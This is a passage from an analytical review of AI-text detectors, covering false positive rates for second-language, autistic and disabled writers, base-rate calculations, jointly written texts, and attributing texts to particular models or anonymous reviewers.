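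The value of a missing record as evidence depends on who would normally have one. Suppose logging is voluntary, and 20% of honest students and 5% of those who hand in a chatbot's work switch it on. A log then multiplies the odds that a student is honest by four. But 80% of honest students and 95% of cheats have no log, so a missing one multiplies the odds of cheating by only about 1.2.

A missing log is stronger evidence of AI use if the school requires one, but still weaker than a teacher might assume. Suppose that 100 students in a year group of 1,000 hand in a chatbot's work and half of them submit no log. If 2% of the 900 honest students also have no log, because of a browser setting or a lost laptop, then 18 of the 68 students without one are honest. A school that punished all 68 for using AI would be wrong about more than a quarter of them. It could fairly hold them to the log rule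 if it had announced the rule in advance and accepted paper drafts from students who don't write at a keyboard. But it would have to talk to the students to find out who wrote the essays.

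## How often human writers are flagged, and what a flag is then worth

The four views differ most over how often detectors flag honest writers. Published false positive rates run from zero to 100%, so a reader can find a study to support almost any policy. Much of the spread comes from differences in the detector, the language and the year of the test, and a rate means little without all three.

### Second-language writers

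The best-known figure comes from a small experiment in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023). The researchers ran seven widely used detectors on 91 essays that Chinese students had written for the TOEFL, an English test for people who want to study abroad, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders, who are about 13. On average the detectors flagged 61.3% of the TOEFL essays and about 5% of the American ones. All seven flagged 18 of the TOEFL essays, and only two were flagged by none.

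The essays that all seven detectors flagged were unusually predictable to a language model. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to give the TOEFL essays a native speaker's vocabulary, the average share flagged fell to about 12%. When they asked it to simplify the American essays, the share rose from 5% to 57%. That rise is hard to interpret, because ChatGPT had reworded the essays and some of the flags may have been right. The TOEFL result still counts heavily against the seven detectors, because they flagged honest students' essays less often after an AI had reworded them.

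The two groups differed in more than their first language. Young adults answering a TOEFL question and 13-year-olds writing for a school assessment would probably produce different prose even if all of them were native English speakers. Liang and colleagues also point out that their samples were small and that most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, which was already old.

Similar figures still circulate. *The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity*, a systematic review about medical students, gives median false positive rates from six experiments of 55.7% for non-native writers and 3.2% for native ones. It concludes that a non-native student is about 17 times as likely to face a false accusation, but the ratio compares how often the two groups are falsely flagged, not how often they are accused. A school also can't use a median over several studies to determine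 how the detector it bought performs today.

Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, ran a newer commercial detector, Plagramme, on the essays from the 2023 experiment. It flagged none of the American essays and 23.1% of the TOEFL essays. The best of the original seven detectors had flagged 48% of the TOEFL essays, so Plagramme is an improvement, but it still wrongly flagged 21 of 91 students. Its scores had almost no correlation with how predictable the text was, so predictability no longer explains the errors, and the researchers don't know what does.

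Al Ali and colleagues ran their main experiment in Czech and found no systematic bias. The detector Plagramme flagged two of 100 essays by learners of Czech and one of 100 by Czech schoolchildren. These samples are too small to exclude a moderate gap, because a detector with a true rate of 5% would flag two or fewer essays in 100 about one time in eight. The learners' essays were less predictable than the children's, apparently because spelling and grammar mistakes are hard for a language model to predict. A learner's small vocabulary makes text more predictable, but Al Ali and colleagues think that mistakes have the larger effect in Czech because its grammar gives learners more chances to make them.

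One of the detectors the researchers trained seemed to favour the native-speaking children because their essays contained non-breaking spaces, an invisible formatting character that the detector treated as a sign of human writing. When the researchers replaced these with ordinary spaces, the detector's accuracy on those essays fell from 72% to 42%, below its accuracy on the learners' essays.

The conditions under which people write can also make detectors appear biased. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of Russian texts, cites a test in which sixteen systems flagged essays by learners of English more often than other essays. The paper suggests that such gaps may partly reflect how regimented the writing was. Many sample essays by second-language writers come from language exams, where they answer a set question using a formula they have practised. If the formula causes the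 flags, native speakers who use it run the same risk of being flagged.

Detectors built for one exam can avoid bias against non-native writers, at least on that exam. Schnell describes work by Jiang and colleagues, who trained detectors on a large collection of GRE essays and found no disadvantage for non-native writers. Hao also concludes from a large dataset that careful development can avoid this bias. A school that buys a general detector can't assume it was developed with the same care for the school's own students.

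### One set of manuscripts, thirteen detectors

*Style as a Confound* is the source of the range from 0% to 100%. Its researchers obtained 135,389 academic manuscripts by non-native English speakers from a professional editing service, both in their original form and as revised by a native-speaking editor. They counted every flag on a manuscript from 2018 to 2022 as an error. The table gives the rates for seven of the 13 detectors.

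| Detector | Original manuscripts flagged | Same manuscripts flagged after human editing |
|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | 100% | 100% |
| RoBERTa | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| BiScope | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

A detector that flags every manuscript has a useless threshold for this kind of text. The researchers ran the publicly downloadable versions of all 13 detectors without adjusting the settings. The 13 don't include Pangram or GPTZero.

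Human editing halved the flag rate for MAGE but raised it for Fast-DetectGPT, so a student who polishes her prose to avoid a flag would need to know which detector her teacher uses. Because every manuscript came from a non-native writer, the study can't show whether native writers are flagged less often.

Some detectors also flag most human writing in Kazakh. Ozaman (2026), in *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, collected 3,811 human passages that were online before ChatGPT and tested five free detectors, all trained on English. One of them, TMR RoBERTa, flagged 81.4% of the human passages in the test set and tended to score human text as more machine-like than AI text. Another, Desklib, flagged 79.6% of the student reports and essays. A third flagged no text at all, human or AI. When Ozaman set the thresholds so that the detectors would flag about 1% of human passages, none of the five caught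 more than 1.3% of the AI text, roughly the same as flagging at random.

These tools were not designed for Kazakh, and GPTZero and Pangram don't list it as a supported language. The result is therefore weak evidence about English, but it does show what happens when a university runs whatever detector it can download. Ozaman also built a detector for Kazakh that flagged 0.9% of human passages and caught 85.2% of the text from models it had trained on. That figure is probably slightly too high, since Ozaman chose the final configuration after seeing test results.

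Shorter human passages can also be flagged more often. One classifier trained on Kazakh flagged 7.6% of human passages at full length and 24.4% when Ozaman cut them to 50 words. This was partly because the machine texts in its training set were shorter than the human ones, so it had learned to associate short texts with AI.

### Autistic writers and students with disabilities

Autistic people have reported that teachers and colleagues mistake their writing for a chatbot's. To test this, Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, collected about 60,000 Reddit posts from 13 forums for autistic people and 12 general forums with a similar style of post. A free detector that OpenAI released in 2019 to recognise GPT-2 flagged 1.9% of the posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of the others.

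That is four more flags per thousand posts. After adjusting for length, predictability and some other features, Chambers and Kelley estimated that the odds of a flag were about 25% higher for the autism forums. With every post cut to exactly 300 words, the odds were 50% higher. The autism-forum posts were no more predictable than the others, so the explanation for the TOEFL essays doesn't apply here.

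The researchers suspect that the true gap is larger, because some people in the autism forums are not autistic and some in the general forums are. Such mixing does shrink a real difference between groups. But the forums differ in subject matter, which could create an apparent difference where no real one exists. Some posts date from as late as 2024, so AI may have written a few of the flagged ones.

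*BAID* (Basu, Zhang and Raheja, 2025) tested four free detectors on essays by American students whose records include disability and English-learner status. The paper describes its measures inconsistently, but on the most natural reading, the detector Desklib wrongly flagged 19% of essays by students with disabilities and 16% of those by other students. The corresponding figures for English learners and other students were 23% and 15%. ZipPy, a simpler program, flagged disabled students' essays less often than other students' essays. If that reading is right, a student's risk of being wrongly flagged depends more on the choice of program than on disability.

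Neither study tested Pangram, GPTZero or a general model such as Gemini, so they don't show how the detectors that schools now buy perform on these writers' work.

### What texts from before ChatGPT can show

Researchers usually measure false positives on texts from before 30 November 2022, because hardly anyone could have had a chatbot write them. Such texts are also plentiful and easy to obtain. An institution may have thousands of its own, written for the same purpose as the texts it now wants to check.

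*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* covers 7,462 applications to an American master's program in public policy from 2020 to 2025, each with at least five essays of 250 to 500 words. The next table shows the range of false positive rates over the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT.

| What counts as a flag | Essays flagged | Applicants with at least one flagged essay |
|---|---|---|
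| Pangram, "AI" | 0.0–0.1% | 0.2–0.5% |
| GPTZero, "AI" with high confidence | 0.1–0.3% | 0.5–1.4% |
| GPTZero, "AI" or "mixed", any confidence | 1.0–1.6% | 4.7–6.8% |
| Pangram, "AI" or "mixed" | 1.4–2.8% | 6.3–11.9% |

The researchers found no sign that errors were more common for international applicants than for Americans. This is the most reassuring result so far for second-language writers, and it comes from essays submitted for real admissions decisions. But admissions essays are a narrow genre, and people who apply to a competitive American master's program write better English than most learners.

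By 2025 GPTZero gave its high-confidence label to 29.4% of essays, and 56.1% of applicants had at least one such essay. These rates had been close to zero for three years, and detector error is very unlikely to explain a rise of that size.

Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) interpret similar evidence more pessimistically in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*. They ran Pangram and GPTZero on 642 published English abstracts from chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. Neither detector flagged any of the 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Of the 336 from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 14.9% and GPTZero 8.9%. They don't call these flags confirmed errors, since nobody knows which of the recent authors used AI.

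The rates differed greatly by field. Pangram flagged 2.1% of recent abstracts in chemistry, 9.6% in computer science, 24.1% in political science and 26.6% in theology. More AI use in the fields with higher rates seems a likelier explanation for most of the gap than detector bias against the style of the humanities. Scores were higher for texts with many long words and much academic vocabulary, but theologians used long words in 2013 too, and neither detector flagged their abstracts then. None of the 306 old abstracts was flagged, so the error rate then was very probably below 1%. If that rate still held, it would account for about three of the 50 or so recent abstracts that Pangram flagged.

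The weak point in this reasoning is the phrase "if it still held", because old texts can't show whether people have since picked up AI phrasing from what they read, or whether grammar checkers and translation programs now make honest writers' prose more like a chatbot's. Plagramme flagged 4% of Czech-language thesis abstracts from 2020 and 2021 and 11% of those from 2023 to 2025. Al Ali and colleagues think the increase may reflect real AI use, but some of it could also come from honest students whose writing has changed.

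Old texts may also be too easy for detectors to recognize as human. Detector companies train on human writing from before ChatGPT, so a test collection from the open web may overlap with the training data. This overlap is much less likely for private admissions essays than for published abstracts.

A date before chatbots doesn't guarantee that a person wrote a text, since machine translation and automatic spam existed long before them. When Ozaman, a native speaker, checked a random sample of 52 supposedly human Kazakh passages, only 33 were sound. Most of the others were broken or read like machine translation. Using such passages as human controls can inflate a false positive rate, but here the detectors did no better on the sound passages. TMR RoBERTa flagged 28 of the 33.

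### From a flag to a probability

Suppose a school receives 1,000 essays, and its detector flags 90% of the AI-written ones and 1% of the human-written ones. If 20% of the essays are AI-written, the detector flags 180 of those 200 and 8 of the 800 human-written ones, so about 4% of its flags are wrong. If only 2% are AI-written, it flags 18 of those 20 and about 10 of the 980 human-written ones, so more than a third of its flags are wrong.

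| AI-written essays in 1,000 | False positive rate | Right flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1% | 180 | 8 | 4% |
| 20 | 1% | 18 | 9.8 | 35% |
| 200 | 0.01% | 180 | 0.08 | 0.04% |
| 20 | 0.01% | 18 | 0.1 | 0.5% |

With b for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false positive rate, the general formula is:

share of flags that are wrong = (1 − b) × f / [(1 − b) × f + b × r]

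At a false positive rate of 0.01%, the base rate hardly matters in practice. A school where 2% of essays are AI-written would expect about one wrong flag in every 10,000 essays it checked. The dispute over the false positive rate matters because a flag is strong evidence that a machine produced the wording if the rate is 0.01%, but only a reason to ask questions if it is 1%. Flags from the Kazakh detectors are worthless. Ozaman calculates that if 5% of submissions were AI-written, 97% of the flags from TMR RoBERTa would fall on honest writers.

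Flags can also be much less reliable for one group of writers than the average false positive rate suggests. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 essays come from second-language students, and the detector flags 5% of their honest essays but only 0.1% of everyone else's. If 2% of essays in each group are AI-written, the detector correctly flags 1.8 essays from second-language students and wrongly flags 4.9. That makes 73% of the flags in this group wrong, compared with 5% for the other students. The false positive rate across the whole school is 0.6%, so a vendor could truthfully advertise it as below 1%.

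Some detectors report a percentage, such as "98% AI-generated". Schnell lists several possible meanings, including the share of sentences that look machine-made or a raw score rescaled to look like a probability. Even a true probability depends on the texts used for calibration. If the company calibrated the score on equal numbers of human and AI texts, a score of 98% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 98/2, or 49. In a class where 2% of essays are AI-written, the prior odds are 1 to 49. Multiplying the two gives even odds, so an essay with that score is equally likely to be human-written or AI-written. In a class where 20% of essays are AI-written, the same score means about a 92% chance that the essay is AI-written.

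A teacher rarely knows the base rate, but a large institution can estimate it from the share of texts that the detector flags:

b = (share flagged − f) / (r − f)

Of the 2025 admissions essays, 29.4% were flagged. If the false positive rate, f, is 0.3%, the highest rate from before ChatGPT, and recall is 90%, then the share of essays written by AI, b, is about 32%, and roughly one flag in 145 is wrong. A teacher with 25 essays can't make this estimate reliably, because one flag more or less changes the share flagged by 4 percentage points.

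### Forty essays by the same student

A student may hand in 40 essays before she leaves school. If each honest essay has a 1% chance of a flag and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one flag is:

1 − 0.99⁴⁰ = 33%

So a third of honest students would be wrongly flagged at least once. That share falls to 4% at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and to 0.4% at a rate of 0.01%.

In practice, false flags on one person's essays are not independent. She brings the same vocabulary and habits to every essay, so whatever triggered the first flag may well trigger another. In an extreme case with the same average of 1%, the detector flags half the essays of one student in fifty and none of anyone else's. After 40 essays, only 2% of students have a flag on their record, but each of them has about 20. Teachers would take the repeated flags as proof of AI use, though they come from the student's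 style. A second flag on the same student is therefore weaker evidence than the first, unless the teacher knows how the detector treats her honest work.

The admissions study gives a rough check on the strength of this effect. Pangram's loosest setting flagged 2.8% of the essays from the 2022 cycle. If errors had been independent across each applicant's five essays, 13.2% of applicants would have had at least one. If the same few people had accounted for all the errors, the figure would have been 2.8%. The actual figure was 11.9%, so most of these errors were scattered across applicants, which fits a lenient setting that catches stray passages. The strict settings, which are the ones a school should use, produced too few errors to tell.

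### What a clean record shows

Pangram flagged none of the 9,687 human texts in the tests by Desai and colleagues, which is still consistent with a false positive rate of up to about 0.03%. A detector with a false positive rate of p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of flagging none of n human texts. Setting this chance at 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that the test can't reasonably exclude, which is about 3 divided by n.

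Even if the false positive rate is 0.03% rather than 0.01%, only about one flag in 60 would be wrong in the school where 2% of essays are AI-written. This calculation accounts only for chance variation in the test, though, and assumes that the school's essays resemble the ones tested. If a detector flagged none of 100 honest essays by autistic teenagers, or none of 100 by recent immigrants, that would rule out only false positive rates above 3% for that group.

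### When two detectors agree

A teacher who doubts one detector may try another, but how much its agreement adds depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Chambers and Kelley tried a second free detector and found that it returned the same scores as the first to two decimal places, presumably because both web pages used the same OpenAI model.

Different programs can also make the same errors because they respond to the same feature of the text. If the seven detectors in the 2023 experiment had erred independently, they would have unanimously flagged at most about three of the 91 essays. They unanimously flagged 18, so seven flags on one of those essays were closer to a single verdict repeated than to seven independent ones.

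Suppose that two detectors each have a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. If their errors were independent, two flags would be 90 × 90, or 8,100, times as likely for an AI essay as for an honest one. But if each detector also flags half of the honest essays that the other flags, and 85% of AI essays are flagged by both, the ratio is 0.85/0.005, or 170. In a class where 2% of essays are AI-written, an essay with two flags would then have a 22% chance of being honest, compared with less than 1% if the errors were independent.

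Some pairs of detectors do work differently. Plagramme's scores correlated only weakly with those of the detectors that Al Ali and colleagues trained, and agreement between such a pair would be stronger evidence than agreement between similar detectors. Running both on honest texts and counting the errors they share would show how much stronger. Disagreement is informative too, and Hao notes that a student may cite conflicting verdicts in her defence.

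### A test that could settle the disagreement

None of these studies tests recent writing that is certain to be human and comes from the groups most at risk of being flagged. A study that did would recruit several thousand people in 2026 and have them write ordinary assignments under conditions that rule out AI. The writers would include second-language students at several levels and people with an autism diagnosis, along with others of the same age doing the same tasks. Without that matching, differences in age or task could explain a difference in flag rates, as they could when TOEFL essays were compared with eighth-graders' essays.

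The main difficulty is ruling out AI without changing how people write. An hour in an exam room rules it out but produces exam prose. Longer sessions on computers without access to a chatbot, spread over a few days and with full typing logs, would produce writing closer to homework. The researchers would also need AI essays on the same assignments to measure recall, since a detector could avoid false positives by flagging nobody.

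Showing that a group's false positive rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 human-written essays from that group with no false flags, and showing that it is below 0.01% takes about 30,000. Each person should write several essays, so that the test reveals whether errors are scattered or keep falling on the same people. The researchers should fix the detector's version, its threshold and the treatment of "mixed" labels before they see any results, because the admissions study shows that the treatment of "mixed" labels alone can change the rate more than tenfold.

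If every group's flag rate were below 0.1%, critics would have to drop the claim that detectors single out second-language or autistic writers, at least for those detectors and assignments. If the average rate were tiny but a few people were repeatedly flagged, Schnell's point that there is no single population of human writing would matter in practice, and no average could justify relying on a flag alone. Companies replace their detectors several times a year, so someone would have to repeat at least part of the test for each new version.

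## Texts written by a person and a machine together

Any false positive rate depends on which texts count as AI-written, and people disagree about that when a person and a model both worked on a text. In August 2026 Pangram labelled a *Wall Street Journal* op-ed by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller as 100% AI-generated. Druckenmiller answered, "Of course I used AI". Paul Gigot, who edits the newspaper's opinion pages, replied that what matters is whether a piece "reflects an author's original argument". Rajendhran and colleagues point out that Pangram's label is about who wrote the words, while Gigot's defence is about who came up with the argument. Both may be right, although Gigot offered no chat logs or drafts as evidence.

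### Eight levels of help

Gehring and Paaßen (2025), in *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education*, arranged the help that students commonly get from AI into eight levels. Their collection, GEDE, contains 916 student essays written before ChatGPT and more than 12,500 essays produced by language models.

| Level | How the essay came about |
|---|---|
| Human | The student wrote it alone |
| Improve-Human | A model made small corrections to the grammar and style of the student's essay |
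| Rewrite-Human | A model rewrote the student's essay but kept its content |
| Summary | A model wrote it from bullet points of the student's content |
| Task and Summary | A model wrote it from the assignment and the bullet points |
| Task | A model wrote it from the assignment alone |
| Rewrite-LLM | One model rewrote another model's essay |
| Humanize | A paraphrasing program disguised a model's essay |

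A school's policy allows essays down to some level in this table and forbids the rest. Gehring and Paaßen tested four detectors (DetectGPT, Fast-DetectGPT, Ghostbuster and a classifier built on RoBERTa), each set to flag 5% of the allowed essays. If the policy allowed only fully human essays, recall, the share of forbidden essays flagged, ranged from 57% to 91%. If it also allowed corrections and rewriting, recall fell to between 22% and 55%. If it allowed everything down to Task and Summary, recall was 7% to 11%, little better than flagging essays at random.

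The detectors did well at most individual levels. The RoBERTa classifier caught at least 99% of the essays that a model had written from bullet points or from the assignment, and disguising an essay made little difference. The detectors had trouble with the two levels where a model revises a student's own essay. When Gehring and Paaßen set the threshold to flag only 5% of these rewritten essays, every detector missed more than half of the essays that a model had written from the assignment alone.

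These four detectors are now old, but a newer one has the same problem. Rajendhran and colleagues ran Pangram 4 on GEDE, reducing its three labels to two, and it flagged 54.6% of the student essays with minor AI corrections and 94.3% of the rewritten ones. For the corrected essays, 54.6% is a rather low recall if a school bans all AI, but a far too high false positive rate if it allows proofreading.

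### Polishing a draft

Many journals and conferences let peer reviewers use AI to polish a review but not to write one. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, tested whether detectors can apply that rule. They had models improve the grammar, flow and clarity of human reviews from 2017 or earlier without changing the content, and discarded any result more than 25% longer than the original. Pangram 3.0 labelled 3.1% of the polished reviews "AI", and GPTZero 3.4%.

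The two detectors agreed much less about the rest. Pangram called 74.7% of the polished reviews human, leaving about 22% "mixed", while GPTZero called only 10.5% human, leaving about 86% "mixed". Nobody disputes how these reviews were written, so most of this gap must come from where each company sets the boundaries of "mixed".

A review's risk of being labeled "AI" also depends on the tool used to polish it. Pangram gave that label to 0.5% of reviews polished by GPT-5 and 5.5% of those polished by Qwen 3, an open model. Grammarly-style corrections didn't cause a comparable problem.

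A model asked to polish a review may also add points of its own. This tends to happen when the reviewer attaches the paper, doesn't ask the model to preserve the content, or sets a generous word limit, and Pangram labels about 20% of such reviews "AI". When a model expanded a reviewer's main points to about four times their length, Pangram labelled more than 90% of the results "AI" rather than "mixed". Reviewers worried about being flagged may run a polished draft through a humanizer, but doing so raised the share of polished reviews that GPTZero labelled "AI" from 3% to 66%.

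### Whose ideas and whose words

Rajendhran and colleagues define a document's ideas as what its author decided to say, including its claims, events and organisation, and its prose as the words used to say it. Their detector, IdeaLens, is meant to classify documents by their ideas alone. Training it directly would require a huge collection of texts with known sources for their ideas, which nobody has. They instead used a million web documents that Pangram had labelled either human or AI, and assumed that the ideas came from the same source as the words. They had models turn each document into an outline and then paraphrase the outline to remove the original wording. A classifier that sees only these outlines has to learn to predict the labels mainly from the content.

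In one test, a model wrote texts from increasingly detailed plans based on human documents. IdeaLens flagged 94.9% of the texts when the model received only a topic, but only 6.8% when it received a full human outline. Pangram 4 flagged 92.4% of the texts written from full human outlines, which is correct if the question is who wrote the words. When the outlines came from AI documents, IdeaLens flagged more than 96% at every level of detail, so longer instructions alone don't explain the drop.

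For the opposite case, the TwiceTold collection contains 50 stories that 17 computer science students and academics wrote in their own words from outlines of stories by GPT-5.6 Sol, without seeing the original stories. Pangram flagged 8% of the collection and IdeaLens flagged 68%. The stories that IdeaLens classified as human mostly followed the outline but added new events or details of the imagined world. It is therefore doubtful that those stories should be labeled "AI ideas", and some of IdeaLens's apparent errors may be fair classifications.

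IdeaLens tends to count an idea as AI-like if its details could apply to anything, it goes beyond the evidence, or it leaves out drawbacks. Weak student essays have these faults too. IdeaLens flagged only 0.01% of 10,000 web pages from before ChatGPT, which is reassuring, but that rate may not hold for homework. It was also trained on Pangram's labels, so it may repeat some of Pangram's mistakes. Rajendhran and colleagues warn against treating its output as conclusive evidence on its own.

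IdeaLens also flagged the ideas in Druckenmiller's op-ed, with a score of 98.3%, above its threshold of 86.3%. That is some evidence against the claim that the argument was originally his. It has no bearing on whether the op-ed states his opinion, since a person can sincerely believe an argument that came from a chatbot or a friend.

General models can now also judge ideas and prose separately. Desai and colleagues asked models for both judgments on each text in a sample of 860 documents, and Claude Fable 5.2 did best.

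| Source of the ideas | Source of the prose | Correct about the prose | Correct about the ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 100% | 100% |
| AI | Person | 100% | 98% |
| AI | AI | 96.5% | 89.2% |
| Person | AI | 81.2% | 99.3% |

The second row covers the 50 TwiceTold stories, so 98% means one mistake. In the last row, Fable 5.2 mistook about 55 of 294 texts for human prose. Some of these errors may occur because researchers build such tests by having new models rewrite old human texts, and an old date can survive the rewriting. When Claude Opus 5.5 argued from a date that such a text was older than language models, its accuracy in judging the prose fell from 80.3% to 35.4%. Detectors may therefore do somewhat better on a polished essay from this year.

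### When an edit makes a text AI-written

A larger part of the gap between 81.2% and 96.5% may come from how the benchmarks define AI prose, since they include even lightly edited human texts. In OpAI-Bench, one of the benchmarks that Desai and colleagues used, the lightest edits changed a median of 2% of the words, or about 15 words in a 750-word essay. The benchmark counts a detector as wrong if it classifies such an essay as human, though most teachers would probably classify it the same way.

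Pangram's makers label a text "AI-assisted" only when the editing passes a threshold, measured by how many short runs of words in the edited text still closely match the human original. In real use Pangram has no original to compare, so it estimates the amount of editing from the finished text. Desai and colleagues did not score Pangram on lightly edited texts, because the two definitions give different answers for them.

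The benchmark's rule suits a competition that bans AI entirely, and a threshold suits a newspaper that lets reporters use AI to tidy their copy. But a detector's accuracy under one definition is a poor guide to its accuracy under the other.

### What an "AI share" of 60% means

For a long text, Pangram bases the AI share it reports on the proportion of segments, or windows, that it flags. A share of 60% therefore doesn't mean that there is a 60% chance the author used AI, or that AI supplied 60% of the ideas. It also doesn't mean that a model chose 60% of the words, because a window that a person drafted and a model reworded can count in full.

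Documents written in different ways can also have the same share of AI text. Desai and colleagues counted AI-assisted text as half when they used Pangram's results, so an essay of ten equal passages scores 60% if a model wrote six and the student wrote four, or if a model wrote two and lightly edited the other eight. A teacher would want to treat those two students differently. A text of about 350 words mostly fits in a single window, so its share will usually be close to 0% or 100%.

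A high share of flagged windows in a long document is still much stronger evidence than one flagged passage. Suppose an author only polished a ten-window paper, and each window has a 3% chance of being wrongly labeled "AI", as in the polished reviews. If the errors were independent, six or more windows would be wrongly flagged in about one in seven million such papers. But an author's style may cause the same error in many windows, and Saha and colleagues could not measure how often this happens because their reviews were too short.

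### People and models that sound alike

Editing an AI draft doesn't fully restore the writer's own style. Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, gave 81 people personal writing tasks such as wedding vows or an apology. The participants wrote alone for some tasks and edited a draft that OpenAI's o4-mini had written from their notes for others. The researchers compared styles with LUAR, one of the verification programs Zeng and Nini used.

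Editing moved the drafts towards each person's own style by about half a standard deviation. The edited drafts were still closer to AI text, and to other people's edited drafts, than to the person's unassisted writing. Participants nevertheless felt that the edited drafts represented their style as well as the texts they had written alone did.

If Anna edits a chatbot's draft, a program may judge that she did not write it. It may also judge that she and a classmate who did the same are one person, an error that Richburg and colleagues' 2024 work suggested. Baumler and colleagues measured how similar texts were, not how a program would attribute them, and they required only two minutes of editing on drafts of about 150 words, so a careful writer with a longer text might recover more of her own style. Switching chatbots may not help much, since *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026)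 cites several studies in which writing with models from different companies still converged in style.

Analysts can also learn less about a writer when a language model has helped with the text. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) describes Reddit posts losing the markers that once hinted at a writer's personality or background. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), classifiers had trouble predicting authors' personal traits from text written with a model's help. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) raises the concern that AI revision may change the features used in stylometry without leaving a visible trace.

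There is much less evidence that people who write without AI have begun to sound like chatbots. *Writing in Symbiosis* (2025) tracked a measure based on perplexity in online discussion and formal writing. In early 2023 the measure moved towards the patterns of language models by 23% in online discussion and 15% in formal writing. By 2024 it had fallen 18% and 12% from its peak, almost back to where it started. The paper attributes the reversal to writers avoiding phrases that had come to sound like AI. The figures can't distinguish people who changed their own style from people who used a chatbot and later hid it better.

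### Writing the rule before choosing the tool

A school that forbids "AI-written" essays has not yet told its students, or its detector, what it forbids. The same essay can pass or fail under rules that all sound reasonable:

| The school's rule | Anna drafts, a chatbot polishes | A chatbot supplies the argument, Anna writes | What could test the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI at any stage | Forbidden | Forbidden | A detector can find some of the polishing but will usually miss the borrowed argument |
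| The words must be Anna's | Forbidden | Allowed | A detector, which is least reliable for light edits |
| The ideas must be Anna's | Allowed | Forbidden | Drafts, chat logs and questions, with an idea detector as a lead at most |

The third rule is close to what many people want. In a survey for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, one respondent wrote that "the key is to separate judgment from expression", meaning that reviewers should form their opinions first and use a model only to word them. A finished review will rarely show whether the reviewer did this. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) reports two proposals that avoid the problem. Many respondents wanted conferences to hold reviewers responsible for the quality of whatever they sign, and some wanted conferences to provide a model that logs how reviewers use it.

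### Evidence that could settle the dispute

An experiment could show whether a rule that allows polishing is enforceable, though not whether polishing ought to count as cheating. Nearly all the mixed texts in these studies come from a researcher's prompt, and even the bullet points in GEDE came from a program that summarised finished essays. A better test would collect typing logs and chatbot conversations from several hundred students as they write real assignments with whatever AI help they like. Teachers could then use those records to judge whether each essay broke a written rule. If the teachers disagreed about many of the essays, the rule would be too vague for any detector to enforce.

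Where the teachers agreed, researchers could count how often a detector flagged the permitted essays and how often it caught the forbidden ones. A false positive rate near 0.1% on polished drafts, with decent recall on essays a model wrote from a few notes, would refute the claim that polishing-only rules are unenforceable. A false positive rate like the 3% that Saha and colleagues measured would confirm it.

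Testing whether unassisted writing is changing requires a separate comparison. An exam board that has kept handwritten scripts could transcribe answers to similar questions from 2019 and 2026, written by candidates of the same age who had no access to a chatbot during the exam. If detectors flagged the newer scripts more often, people would have picked up habits from machine-generated text, and false positive rates measured on old texts would underestimate the rate for today's writers.

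## Naming a particular model or person from a single text

In 2026 general language models became able, in many cases, to name the model or person that wrote a single text without samples for comparison. A laboratory that suspects a rival of copying its model needs to know which model produced a text, and an author who has received a hostile anonymous review may badly want the reviewer's name. Schools that restrict AI rarely need to know which company's chatbot a student used.

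### Candidates or no candidates

If an analyst knows that one of ten people wrote an unsigned letter, a random guess has a one in ten chance of being right. Without a list of candidates, the writer could be almost anyone, and the analyst also has to recognise when the text gives too little evidence to name anyone.

Desai and colleagues measured how much a list of possible names helps a model identify a reviewer. They gave Claude Fable 5.2 a sample of 2,000 anonymous reviews from the ICML 2020 conference and asked who wrote each one. It named the right reviewer for 55% of them. When the prompt included the 3,672 names on the conference's public list of reviewers, the share rose to 76%. The highest possible score with the list was 84%, because the model was told to choose from it and some reviewers had kept their names off.

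### Which model wrote it

Most methods for model attribution are classifiers trained on texts from a fixed set of models, so they choose from a fixed list. *Authorship Attribution in Multilingual Machine-Generated Texts* (La Cava, Macko and colleagues, 2025) tested eight methods on news articles in 18 languages, each written by a person or by one of seven older models such as GPT-3.5. The best three had an F1 score of at least 0.9 when trained on all the languages, compared with 0.125 for guessing. Methods trained on only a few languages transferred poorly to other language families and scripts.

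New models are a bigger problem for such classifiers. In *Who Wrote the Book?*, Shetty, Xu and colleagues (2026) had ten models write books averaging 49,000 words from their own outlines. They trained existing methods on books by nine of the models and tested them on books by the tenth. Performance fell by as much as 70%, and by up to 90% when the training set had only three to five books per model. So even a whole book may not be enough to identify a model the classifier wasn't trained on.

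Shetty and colleagues propose TRACE, a method that needs little training data. A small language model processes a book and ranks the possible next words at each point, and TRACE records the rank of the actual next word. If three words in a row have ranks of 2, 40 and 310, TRACE counts one step from 2 to 40 and one from 40 to 310. The counts for the whole book form a grid, which TRACE compares with grids from books of known origin.

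Desai and colleagues instead asked general models which AI had written a text, without giving them a list of candidates or training them for the task. The test set was 2,542 English stories, news articles and op-eds by 34 models from 11 laboratories.

| Model used as detector | Right laboratory: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google texts | Right laboratory: texts from the other eight | Exact model, all texts |
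|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

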